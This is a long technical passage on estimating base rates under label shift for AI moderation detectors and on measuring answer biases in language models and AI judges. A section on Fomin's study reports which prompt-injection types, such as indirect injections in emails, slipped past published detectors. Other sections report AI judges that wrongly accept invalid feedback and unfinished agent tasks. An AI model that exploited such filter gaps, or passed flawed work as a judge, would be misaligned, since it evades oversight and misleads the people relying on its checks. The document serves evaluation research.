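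Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum of the likelihood, an estimate that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar later proved that the likelihood is concave, so EM reaches the global maximum (*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, 2020).

Correcting for a base-rate change that hasn't happened can slightly reduce accuracy, so Saerens and colleagues suggest running a likelihood-ratio test first. The test compares how probable the live data are under the estimated base rate and under the training base rate. A team would apply the correction only if the difference is statistically significant.

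The method requires scores that are close to the true probabilities for the training mix, training cases picked by class and not by their features, and a live sample large enough to give a stable average.

EM needs very accurate scores when the new base rate is far from that of the training data. Suppose the detector gives scores of 0.95 and 0.05 where 0.9 and 0.1 would be right. It still flags the same messages, but EM would now estimate a base rate of 14.4% in traffic that is 10% harmful. In traffic with one harmful message in a thousand, it would estimate 5.6%, which is 56 times too high. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) analyses a two-score classifier of this kind and finds that the error grows with both the miscalibration and the distance of the new base rate from one half.

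Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers commonly use *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant. For two classes, this moves every probability toward or away from one half. It cannot remove a lean toward one answer, because correcting log-odds that are consistently too high requires subtraction. Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling often left systematic errors of this kind, and they got their best results from methods that also add a constant for each class.

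Alexandari and colleagues also changed the first step of EM. They enter the model's average score on held-out data from the original mix, instead of the true training base rate. Entering the true rate can cause an error when the model leans toward one answer. If its scores average 0.6 on balanced data and the user enters 0.5, EM will estimate a shift even when there isn't one. They proved that with their change, given enough data, EM returns the average score that was entered if nothing has changed.

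### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

An older method needs only yes-or-no answers. It sets the observed flag rate equal to π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR, and solving for the base rate gives

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

A team measures TPR and FPR on labelled data, runs the detector on live traffic and puts the flag rate into the formula. For the 90/90 detector and a flag rate of 18%, the estimated base rate is (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 10%, which matches the EM estimate.

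Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. Tasche traces solutions to this problem back to at least 1966. The denominator is Youden's J. If TPR equals FPR, J is zero and the formula is undefined, because, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, such a test gives a positive result just as often for healthy people as for ill ones. When J is between 0 and 1, dividing by it enlarges any error in the numerator, by a factor of 1.25 if J is 0.8 and 10 if J is 0.1.

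The base rate can also be higher than the flag rate. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia model trained on X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. It flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in one week of January. They suspect that the true rate is even higher than 5%, because the model was trained when pneumonia was rare and learned to flag few patients. For example, if the model had a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.04%, the formula implies that it would flag 0.1% of patients in an ordinary month, and that a flag rate of 5% would mean about 8.3% had pneumonia.

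Lipton and colleagues extend the method to any number of classes and call it *black-box shift estimation*. It uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer to cases of each class:

1. Run the classifier on labelled cases from the original mix, and record the share of cases with each combination of true class and answer. These shares form the matrix C.
2. Run it on unlabelled live cases, and record the share that gets each answer. Call this list of shares μ.
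3. Solve C · w = μ for w. Each entry of w is the ratio of a class's live share to its original share.

The method requires three assumptions. The change must be a label shift, every class that occurs in live traffic must also occur in the labelled data, and the confusion matrix must be invertible, which for two classes means that TPR and FPR differ. The classifier does not have to be calibrated, unbiased or even very accurate. The method can therefore be used with a language model that answers only in words, provided that its prompt and settings stay fixed. A developer could then estimate how much of the traffic is harmful, but still could not tell which flags are correct.

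Under the same assumptions, the base rates have changed if and only if the distribution of the classifier's answers has changed. A team can therefore check for a change by comparing the flag rates of two periods. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, find that comparing a classifier's outputs also detects many shifts that are not label shifts. The comparison is therefore useful for raising an alarm, but it doesn't show what caused the change. They also note that correcting for a shift is impossible without some assumption about its type.

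Matrix inversion can produce impossible base rates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each of two classes and puts every case in a new sample into the first class. The formula then gives shares of 133% and −33%. A moderation team will also get a negative estimate whenever its flag rate is below the measured FPR. People commonly replace a negative estimate with zero. Sipka and colleagues instead choose the base rates that make the classifier's observed answers most probable, requiring that no rate be negative and that the rates sum to one. With two classes this gives the same result as replacing negative values with zero, but with many classes it also adjusts the other estimates sensibly. An estimate of zero from either method is weak evidence that there are no positives.

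### Choosing between the two methods, and later refinements

Tasche shows that, under label shift, both EM and the adjusted flag rate would give the exact base rate if a team could observe the whole population. Another published method, CDE-Iterate, fails this test. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because it does not show how large a method's errors will be in a finite sample.

EM treats a flag with a score of 0.999 as stronger evidence than one with a score of 0.51, while the confusion matrix method counts them equally. Garg and colleagues show that inverting the matrix is roughly equivalent to running the likelihood method with very coarse calibration, in which every case with the same answer gets the same probability. EM is therefore usually more precise. In an experiment by Saerens and colleagues where the true rate was 10%, EM gave an estimate of 14.7% and the matrix gave 18.1%.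 EM loses this advantage if the scores are poorly calibrated, a condition that *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) also gives in its review of earlier results. A team with well-calibrated scores should probably use EM, but a team that has only the model's answers has to use the matrix.

Once a team has the estimate, it can retrain the model with more weight on the classes that have become more common, as Lipton and colleagues do, or apply the odds correction to the existing scores. Garg and colleagues caution that the weights may not work well for training very large neural networks. The odds correction is also quicker to repeat when the base rate changes again.

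*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) tries to relax the requirements of EM. The method starts with the cases about which the classifier is most confident and counts its answers to get a first estimate of the class shares. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, correcting each score with the current estimate and adding the resulting answer to the count. Only the most probable class has to be right after the correction, so the exact probabilities matter less. However, the method also assumes that the confident answers are almost all correct, which is risky when positives are rare. Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful, and the classifier is confident about nearly every message but confidently wrong about 0.5% of the harmless ones. The first estimate of the harmful share would then be about six times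 the true share.

Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, add a probability distribution over the possible class shares and update it from the data. One version of their method updates the estimate after each new case, which would suit a platform whose base rate can change within a day. They find that estimates that adapt faster are also noisier.

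### Why rare positives are hard to count

Neither method works well when the base rate is much smaller than the FPR. For example, if a detector with a TPR of 90% and a measured FPR of 1% flags 1.2% of live traffic, the estimated base rate is (0.012 − 0.010) / 0.89, or 0.22%, which is about 2,200 harmful messages in a million. If its FPR is really 1.15%, the estimate falls to 0.06%, or about 560 in a million.

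| True FPR | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 0.85% | 0.39% |
| 1.00% | 0.22% |
| 1.15% | 0.06% |
| 1.20% | 0% |

An error in the TPR changes the estimate much less. If the detector catches 80% of harmful messages instead of 90%, the estimate rises from 0.22% to 0.25%.

A balanced test set is usually far too small to measure the false positive rate (FPR) precisely enough to estimate a low base rate. If the detector wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless messages, a 95% confidence interval for the FPR runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the base rate could be anything from zero to about 0.8%. Measuring the FPR to within 0.05 percentage points would take roughly 150,000 harmless messages. Extra harmful messages would help very little, so the test set should consist mostly of harmless ones. More unlabelled traffic wouldn't help much either, since a million messages already give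 the flag rate to within about 0.02 percentage points.

When positives are this rare, the flag rate is better evidence about the FPR than about the base rate. If a team has good reason to think that at most 0.3% of its traffic is harmful, a flag rate of 1.2% implies a live FPR between about 0.9% and 1.2%. That range is much narrower than the one from the balanced test.

The same problem became prominent early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a Stanford team tested a sample of people in Santa Clara County, California, for the coronavirus. About 1.5% tested positive, and an FPR of 1.5% could have produced that many positives even if no one had been infected. The team's 95% interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) gives a wider interval, 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly because it allows the test's accuracy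 to vary between laboratories.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recommend modelling this variation so that the estimate reflects uncertainty about the test's error rates. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, likewise fault the Rogan–Gladen estimator for treating the error rates as known. For an AI detector, such a model would at least give the team an interval that accounts for this uncertainty, even if it ran from zero to several times the best estimate.

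### When harmless cases differ from those in the test

Larger test sets reduce sampling error, but they can't fix an FPR measured on the wrong kinds of harmless messages. A detector may almost never flag a question about cooking, but often flag a news report about a shooting or a scene from a crime novel. Its FPR on a test is therefore an average over whatever mixture of harmless messages the test's builder collected.

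*From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026) addresses this problem in a system that uses vibration data to detect faults in industrial equipment. People reviewed the system's alarms, and their false positive rate depended on how difficult the recordings were. It was 57.9% in a blind test of only the hardest cases. The paper therefore applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each pool of recordings separately, using a false positive rate of 5% to 10% where faults are easy to hear and 15% to 30% where many cases are hard.

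A small change in the mixture of harmless messages can mislead a moderation team. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary messages and 10.5% of borderline ones, such as news reports and fiction about violence. If 5% of the harmless messages in the test are borderline, the measured FPR is 1%. If 6.5% of the harmless messages in live traffic are borderline, the live FPR is 1.15%, even though the detector and each type of message are the same. This difference cut the estimated base rate from 0.22% to 0.06%. Both pairs of FPR and base rate fit a flag rate of 1.2%, so the team can't tell from the flag rate alone which pair is correct.

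One response is to model the types of message explicitly. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* divides each class into subclasses, assumes that only their proportions change, and estimates those proportions from unlabelled data. In the example, the method could in principle detect an increase in borderline messages, provided that the scores separated them from harmful ones. It could not account for a type of harmless message that was missing from the original data.

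These methods assume that the harmless cases in the test resemble the harmless cases in use. In moderation, this is the assumption most likely to fail. Test builders who find harmful cases by keyword may take the harmless ones from the same searches, or deliberately write them to look almost harmful. Live harmless traffic is also far more varied than live harmful traffic, and it changes with the news, the users and the product.

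## Experiments that change the class mix

Researchers can test the effect of a new base rate by keeping a system's answers to a labelled test set and changing only how many cases of each class they count. The kinds of cases within each class stay the same, so this is a pure label shift, and any change in the results comes from the class mix or from chance.

### How the resampling works

The experiment has four steps:

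1. Run the system once on a labelled test set and save its score for every case.
2. Choose new class shares, such as 10% harmful and 90% harmless.
3. Draw cases at random from each class, with replacement, until the sample has those shares.
4. Evaluate the saved scores on the new sample, then repeat with other shares.

The shares usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. A number called α sets how much they vary. When α is 10, the mixes stay fairly close to the centre of the distribution, but when it is 0.1, a few classes often make up nearly the whole sample.

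For yes-or-no decisions at a fixed threshold, the accuracy formula already gives the result for any class mix, because TPR and TNR don't change, so there is no need to resample. Resampling is useful for testing calibration and corrections that have to estimate the new mix from a limited number of unlabelled cases.

Resampling cannot create new cases, though. If a test set has 125 cases in a class and the new sample needs 873, each case must appear about seven times. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 cases contains about one positive. Most of these experiments therefore test moderate changes in the class mix and give little direct evidence about very rare classes.

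### Corrections tested on image classifiers

Alexandari and colleagues used this design in 2020 to compare ways of estimating the new class shares. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, they drew mixes with an α of 0.1 and gave each method 8,000 images. They measured the squared error in the estimated ratio of new to old class shares. With the network's raw scores, EM had a median error of 0.00795, almost nine times the 0.00092 of a version of the confusion matrix method. Calibrating the scores with an added constant for each class cut EM's error to 0.00022, about a quarter of the matrix method's.

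They also tested a classifier that grades eye disease from photos of the retina. In the original data, 73% of the eyes were healthy. When only half were healthy, applying EM to the raw scores raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, and calibrating the scores before applying EM raised it by 4.6 points.

The next year, Sipka and colleagues trained networks on equal classes and tested them on a very uneven mix, which is close to how a detector built on balanced data is used. On Places365, a set of photos of 365 kinds of scene, accuracy was 58.2% without a correction, about 82% with a correction based on estimated class shares, and 88.1% with one based on the true shares. Using the estimates therefore gave about four fifths of the possible gain. It gave less than half when the training data was uneven and the test classes were equal.

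Two of their other results limit the earlier advice. For networks trained on uneven data, calibration with a constant for each class often lowered accuracy. On ImageNet it reduced EM's accuracy from 34.6% to 27.3%, possibly because the constants overfitted the validation set. The gains were also much smaller on two tasks where the class shares differed naturally. Accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.2% for a classifier trained on web images, and from 38.0% to 41.4% for a plant classifier. These were different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the gains may have been smaller because images from a new source usually differ in more than their class shares.

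More recently, Zhang and colleagues reported that their incremental method consistently beat EM on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Classifiers recognise most of these images easily, which suits a method that relies on confident answers, so the results are weaker evidence about rare and ambiguous harmful messages.

### Typed decision models on five datasets

All of these image classifiers learned from data with known class shares. A *zero-shot* model, which sorts cases from a written description of the classes, has no training data for the task, so there are no original shares to enter into the correction. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) studied this problem in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, using *typed decision models*, which take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option without writing a reply.

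The researchers tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 whose vendor describes it as calibrated, and two open models, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B. For comparison, they included the general-purpose Qwen3.5 models that the open ones are based on, and two classifiers trained on each task. The classifiers were the neural network DeBERTa and a simple model based on word counts.

Two of the five datasets, CLINC150 and HWU64, contain requests to a voice assistant. TREC-6 contains questions sorted by answer type, and HateXplain contains social media posts sorted into hate speech, offensive speech and neither. FPB contains sentences from financial news, labelled positive, negative or neutral for the company's share price. On CLINC150 and HWU64, the models chose from about 20 options that always included the right one, so those results are probably better than a full system would achieve.

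#### Error rates in different mixes

Iqbal and colleagues set each system's confidence threshold to accept about 80% of its answers on development data. They kept the threshold fixed and measured the error rate among accepted answers in 200 random mixes with an α of 1. The table shows how far this rate rose on FPB, in percentage points.

| System | Average rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.4 | 12.4 |
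| Nimble-9B | 2.3 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.1 | 34.7 |
| DeBERTa | 0.0 | 5.9 |

The small average changes in error rate are weak evidence that the systems are robust, because the random mixes are centred on the training mix. The error rate rises when a mix has more of a difficult class and falls when it has less, so the changes roughly cancel over many mixes. A deployed system faces one mix at a time, so the largest rises matter more to its users than the average.

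Nimble shows how a lean can produce such differences. Its developers started from Qwen3.5-9B and trained a small add-on on 2,676 synthetic examples. On FPB, the add-on made the model much less likely to answer "neutral". Its accuracy fell from 64% to 36% on neutral sentences, but rose from 88% to 96% on positive ones and from 89% to 95% on negative ones. These rates are enough to calculate each model's accuracy on other mixes. In the next table, half of the non-neutral sentences are positive and half are negative.

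| Share of neutral sentences | Qwen3.5-9B accuracy | Nimble-9B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 90% |
| One third | 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 67% | 42% |

On a test with equal classes, Nimble is about 5 points worse than the model it came from. The gap was 13.5 points on the actual test set, where 58% of sentences were neutral, and it grows to 25 points if nine in ten are neutral. If fewer than about one in five are neutral, Nimble does better than the original model.

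#### Calibration in different mixes

To measure calibration, Iqbal and colleagues grouped answers by the model's confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Resampling increased this error by up to 1.4 points even when the mix stayed the same, so they compared each new mix with a resampled version of the original.

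The error rose by less than 1.5 points on average for most systems when α was 1. When α was 0.1, the largest average rise was 4.8 points, for Tev1-4B on FPB. But some models were badly calibrated even before the mix changed. On HateXplain, the zero-shot systems had errors of 21 to 34 points. Jev was at least 90% confident about 45.5% of the posts, and only 67.4% of those answers were right.

This measure can also miss a lean, because it uses only the model's confidence in the answer it chose. In a simulation with 150 classes, Iqbal and colleagues multiplied each class's probability by a random factor, so that the model favoured some answers over others. The calibration error rose only from 1.0 to 1.2 points.

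The study provides little evidence that a new class mix affects Jev more than a trained classifier. In the main test, which used 50 fixed mixes, Jev's calibration error on FPB grew by 1.7 points more than DeBERTa's, a statistically significant difference. Over 2,000 mixes, the average difference was only 0.4 points. The difference had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across mixes, so an average over 50 mixes has a standard error of almost 0.8. Iqbal and colleagues had also used the FPB test data while building their software. When α was 0.1, Jev's error grew more than DeBERTa's on all five datasets, but the word-count classifier's grew more than Jev's on two of them, so training on the task does not guarantee stability.

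#### Implicit priors and what they can correct

Iqbal and colleagues replaced the missing training shares with each model's *implicit prior*, its average predicted probability for each class on unlabelled development data. They compared this prior with the true class mix using the total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two equal.

| Dataset | Distance for the five zero-shot models |
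|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.014 to 0.033 |
| HWU64 | 0.052 to 0.084 |
| TREC-6 | 0.029 to 0.115 |
| FPB | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| HateXplain | 0.23 to 0.27 |

A model's lean shows in its implicit prior, the average probability it gives each class. Neutral sentences made up 59.5% of the FPB development data, but Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of 41.0%, and Nimble only 22.7%. On HateXplain, 30.9% of the posts were hate speech, but the three typed decision models gave that class average probabilities between 44% and 58%. A team that used one of them as a moderation filter without calibrating it would probably flag too many posts.

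The next table compares several corrections by the calibration error that remained, in percentage points, averaged over 200 mixes with an α of 1.

| Correction | Jev, FPB | Jev, HateXplain | Nimble-9B, FPB | Nimble-9B, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 32.5 |
| EM with the implicit prior | 8.9 | 25.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| EM with the true original shares | 17.2 | 35.2 | 46.1 | 41.4 |
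| True new shares supplied | 6.3 | 18.3 | 10.1 | 21.3 |
| Calibration on labelled data, then EM | 3.8 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

EM did harm when it started from the true original shares, which supports the advice of Alexandari and colleagues to start from the average score. But starting from the implicit prior corrects only for later changes in the mix and leaves the lean in place. When the mix had not changed, it changed Jev's calibration error by 0.4 points or less.

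Even correcting with the true new class shares removed less of the error than using labelled data did. For these models, badly calibrated scores were a larger problem than not knowing the base rate. Another correction that needs no labels did even worse. It runs the model on an empty or meaningless text and divides later probabilities by the result, to remove any preference between the answers. On FPB, it raised Jev's error from 10.7 to 47.2 points.

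The labelled calibration used the whole development set, 775 sentences for FPB and 1,921 posts for HateXplain. Iqbal and colleagues did not test whether a smaller set would be enough, but they tested retraining with few labels, using the original class mix. With 100 labelled examples, a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B beat Jev by 8.5 points of macro-F1 on FPB and 7.0 on HateXplain. Macro-F1 combines precision and TPR for each class and averages over the classes. On CLINC150, where Jev was already very accurate, DeBERTa did not clearly beat it even with almost 15,000 labels.

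Iqbal and colleagues describe their design as an optimistic case for correcting the base rate, since the cases within each class never change.

### Prompt classifiers on unfamiliar datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) changed the cases as well. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets and trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models. Fomin trained each classifier on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out.

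With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. A new base rate alone would not lower a fixed classifier's AUC. But Fomin used a separate classifier for each left-out dataset and pooled their scores, so part of the fall may come from the classifiers scoring on slightly different scales.

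Datasets with only one class give clearer evidence. One contains only harmless emails from the company Enron, and another, Mosscap, contains only malicious prompts.

| Dataset | Error rate when the dataset was also in training | Error rate when it was left out |
|---|---|---|
| Enron (all harmless) | 0.8% | 17.4% |
| Mosscap (all malicious) | 0.5% | 20.6% |

The base rate is zero in both Enron tests and 100% in both Mosscap tests, so a change in class mix cannot explain these losses. The tests used different samples from each dataset, but that is unlikely to account for gaps this large. The classifiers may have partly learned to recognise the datasets. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and if a dataset has only one class, knowing that a prompt came from it is enough to label the prompt correctly. Fomin does not claim that this explains the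 whole gap, because removing the features most tied to particular datasets hardly changed the results. Balancing the classes in training did not help either.

The FPR also differed greatly between sources of harmless text that the classifier was not trained on. It was 0.4% for a set of everyday instructions and questions and 17.4% for the Enron emails. With a TPR of 80% and one malicious prompt in a thousand, precision would be about 17% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

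A threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. F1 depends on the base rate, so some of this spread could come from the different class mixes. But the mix can't be the only cause, because the best threshold was 0.01 both for a dataset that was 95% malicious and for one that was 37% malicious.

Fomin also ran two published prompt-injection detectors at their usual settings. One, from Deepset, caught 99.8% of the attacks but had an FPR of 82.4%. Its balanced accuracy is about 59%, so this lean is too extreme for a balanced test to hide. If its scores follow the two normal curves used earlier, moving the threshold to the midpoint between them would raise balanced accuracy to about 83%. At its usual setting, the detector would flag about 823,000 harmless messages in a million messages with 1,000 attacks.

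The other detector, from ProtectAI, had an FPR of 4.2%, and its TPR depended on the type of attack. It caught all the attempts to extract hidden information and 73.6% of the jailbreaks, which try to get round a model's safety rules. But it caught only 8% of the indirect injections, in which the malicious instruction is inside material such as an email. It caught none of the plainly harmful requests, though that result is a little unfair to a tool built to detect prompt injection. Even at the same base rate, this detector could catch most attacks or hardly any, depending on which type was common.

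Resampling changes the class mix but keeps the same cases, so an evaluator can attribute a loss to the base rate but cannot tell whether error rates will change in use. Leaving out datasets can reveal such a change, but if a left-out dataset also has a different class mix, the loss in accuracy has at least two possible causes. To combine the designs, an evaluator can measure TPR and FPR on unfamiliar datasets and then calculate the results for the expected base rate. For live traffic of Enron-like emails with one malicious message in a thousand, the FPR from the familiar test gives an estimate of about 8,000 false alarms per million messages, while the FPR from the unfamiliar test gives about 174,000.

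## Leans measured in language models and AI judges

The calculation that turned Fomin's error rates into false alarms in live traffic also works for language models that answer in words. It is needed because most laboratory studies of leans in language models used balanced or nearly balanced tests, which can show that a lean exists but don't measure the harm it does when one class is rare. The main exception is a study of AI judges in which only about 7.5% of the items were bad, so it measured the harm directly.

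### Yes-or-no questions

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this bias, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. The models did nine classification tasks based on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. In the neutral version of a question, the model chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. In other versions, it answered yes or no, for example to whether the clause was valid or whether it disagreed that the clause was valid.

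In English, all five models called fewer clauses valid when the question suggested that answer, which is the opposite of acquiescence bias. The table, calculated from Braun's counts for 3,394 English questions, shows how often each model rejected the suggested answer.

| Model | Two options | "Is it valid?" | "Do you disagree that it is valid?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 59% |
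| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 62% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27b | 12% | 29% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 57% |

Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no", whatever it means in context, but their answers to the "disagree" questions fit a lean toward rejecting the statement better. Part of Braun's evidence is that four of the five models said "no" to these questions more often than they chose the second option ("void") in the neutral version. However, a "no" to "do you disagree that it is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so it should be compared with the first option ("valid"). GPT-4o chose that option on 63% of the neutral questions but said "no" to only 43% of the "disagree" questions. The other four models also said "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. The models may simply have handled the double negative badly.

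The pattern did not carry over to other languages. In German, changing to a yes-or-no question more than tripled Mistral's choices of the second option and cut GPT-4o's by 24%. Braun tested only legal texts and tried only one wording of each version.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) explains why results like these are hard to interpret. A single "yes" combines a verdict, a word and a position in the printed list of options, and a model may favour any of them. The study varied each separately for ten frontier models, over twenty moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Biases were widespread but took a different form in each model, and the largest were almost entirely about the surface form of the answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise finds that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward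 "no", so a developer can't safely assume which way a new model will lean.

Two of Braun's English tasks show that a lean toward "no" can help or harm, depending on the errors a model was already making. On a task about non-compete clauses, Llama-3.3-70B made only 9 false positives with the neutral question, so a shift toward "no" could correct very few errors, and it lowered accuracy. On a task about confidentiality, Mistral made 40 false positives, 48% of the total, and the shift raised its accuracy.

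### What happens when researchers remove the lean

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) measured answer preferences in 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families. Their yes-or-no tests covered arithmetic, reading comprehension and everyday knowledge, with "yes" and "no" each correct half the time. The models generally leaned moderately toward "no", though the lean was usually weaker in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

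They measure bias as the distance between a model's mix of answers and an even split. On a balanced yes-or-no test, this distance is half the absolute difference between TPR and TNR. A reader can therefore recover both rates, since adding the distance to the accuracy gives the higher rate and subtracting it gives the lower.

To correct the lean, Bhatt and Ivanova took 100 questions, half with the right answer "yes" and half with "no", and averaged the model's log-probabilities for "yes" and for "no" separately. They subtracted these averages from the model's log-probabilities on all other questions. Like the prior-odds correction, this moves the threshold but keeps the cases in the same order. The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on a test of everyday knowledge (EWoK) and a test of reading comprehension (bAbI). The figures in the two middle columns are based on the assumption that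 the lean was toward "no".

| Test and version | "Yes" cases right | "No" cases right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWoK, instruction-tuned | 63% | 87% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| EWoK, base | 35% | 96% | 65.9% | 72.5% |
| bAbI, instruction-tuned | 74% | 100% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
| bAbI, base | 18% | 100% | 59.0% | 87.9% |

The first row is a clear laboratory example of a balanced score hiding a lean. The model was 24 points better on "no" cases than on "yes" cases, and the correction removed about 85% of the bias, but accuracy rose by only half a point. In the last row, the lean was extreme enough to lower the score. The base model recognised few "yes" cases, but its probabilities separated "yes" from "no" cases well enough that moving the threshold brought accuracy to 88%.

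Removing a lean can lower accuracy in real use. The correction in the first row would cut accuracy from about 87% to about 75% if the right answer were nearly always "no", and raise it from about 63% to about 75% if the right answer were nearly always "yes". These figures are projections, because Bhatt and Ivanova tested only balanced sets.

A correction also has to fit the model and prompt. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied one model's correction to another model in the same family, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of trials. The rate was also about 10% when they moved a correction between prompts, and about 22% between datasets.

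Stating the base rate in the prompt can move a model's threshold, but a developer still has to measure where it ends up. Laubrock tested the effect of stating base rates on six open base models and their post-trained versions, which judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. When the stated base rate changes, an ideal observer's log-odds change by exactly as much as the prior log-odds. The base models adjusted too little, and most of the post-trained models adjusted too much.

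### Judges that accept too much

For a judge that grades one answer at a time, a good answer is the positive case, so a low TNR means the judge accepts many bad answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured TPR and TNR for 14 language models. The models judged feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it, almost 6,000 items, and found about 7.5% of it invalid because it was incorrect or referred to code that didn't exist.

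Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this *agreeableness bias*. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts on 90.7% of the items, less than the 92.5% it would score by accepting everything. Only about a third of the items it rejected would be invalid.

In this study, the skewed mix hid the problem. Such a judge has a balanced accuracy of 60.5%, which is low enough to raise concern but wouldn't show which way the judge leans.

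Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least agreeable judge, with a TNR of 53.5% and a TPR of 83.8%. For every 1,000 items in this mix, it would catch 40 of the 75 invalid ones but reject about 150 valid ones. The judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would catch 19 invalid items and reject 37 valid ones. Gemini has the higher balanced accuracy (68.7%) but the lower plain accuracy (81.5%). Which judge is the better filter depends on how much worse it is to give a student wrong advice than to withhold good advice.

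The leans also distorted estimates of how good each writer was. The experts judged 92.8% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus valid, while the 14 judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. Across the study, estimates were more often too high than too low, but the largest error was the 75.2% estimate, which was 17.6 points too low.

Adding more judges helped little because they tended to miss the same invalid feedback. More than a quarter of it got past all 14 judges, and a majority vote rejected only 19.2%. Rejecting an item when at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, with a TPR of 95.5%, but Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose four as the threshold.

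A statistical model that gives each judge its own TPR and TNR produced better estimates. With human labels for five of the six writers, its largest error on the remaining writer was 1.2 points. With no human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points, because agreement between judges with the same lean looks much like evidence that they are right. These results are direct evidence of harm in a skewed mix, though only for one task.

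A lean toward acceptance also appears in judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. In *OSReward* (2026), wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, was stricter and missed more real successes. These ratios compare error counts, so they would change with the share of tasks the agents complete.

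### Examples that change a judge's lean

Developers often put a few graded examples in a judge's prompt. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the mix of verdicts in those examples affects the judge's own verdicts. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, graded answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. They gave it the same 200 answers from each of two datasets every time, along with four examples, of which one, two or three were acceptances. Two people also labelled every answer, and another model settled their disagreements.

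By consensus, human raters accepted 56.5% of the answers from NExT-QA and 63.5% of those from MSVD-QA. Both error rates in the table follow from the published counts.

| Dataset and accepted examples | Judge's acceptance rate | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA, 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 38% | 27% | 63 |
| NExT-QA, 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | 46% | 37% | 82 |
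| NExT-QA, 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | 38% | 32% | 69 |
| NExT-QA, 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 76% | 6% | 73 |
| MSVD-QA, 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 42% | 24% | 61 |
| MSVD-QA, 2 of 4 (first set) | 61.5% | 48% | 31% | 74 |
| MSVD-QA, 2 of 4 (second set) | 66.0% | 44% | 21% | 59 |
| MSVD-QA, 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 71% | 10% | 65 |

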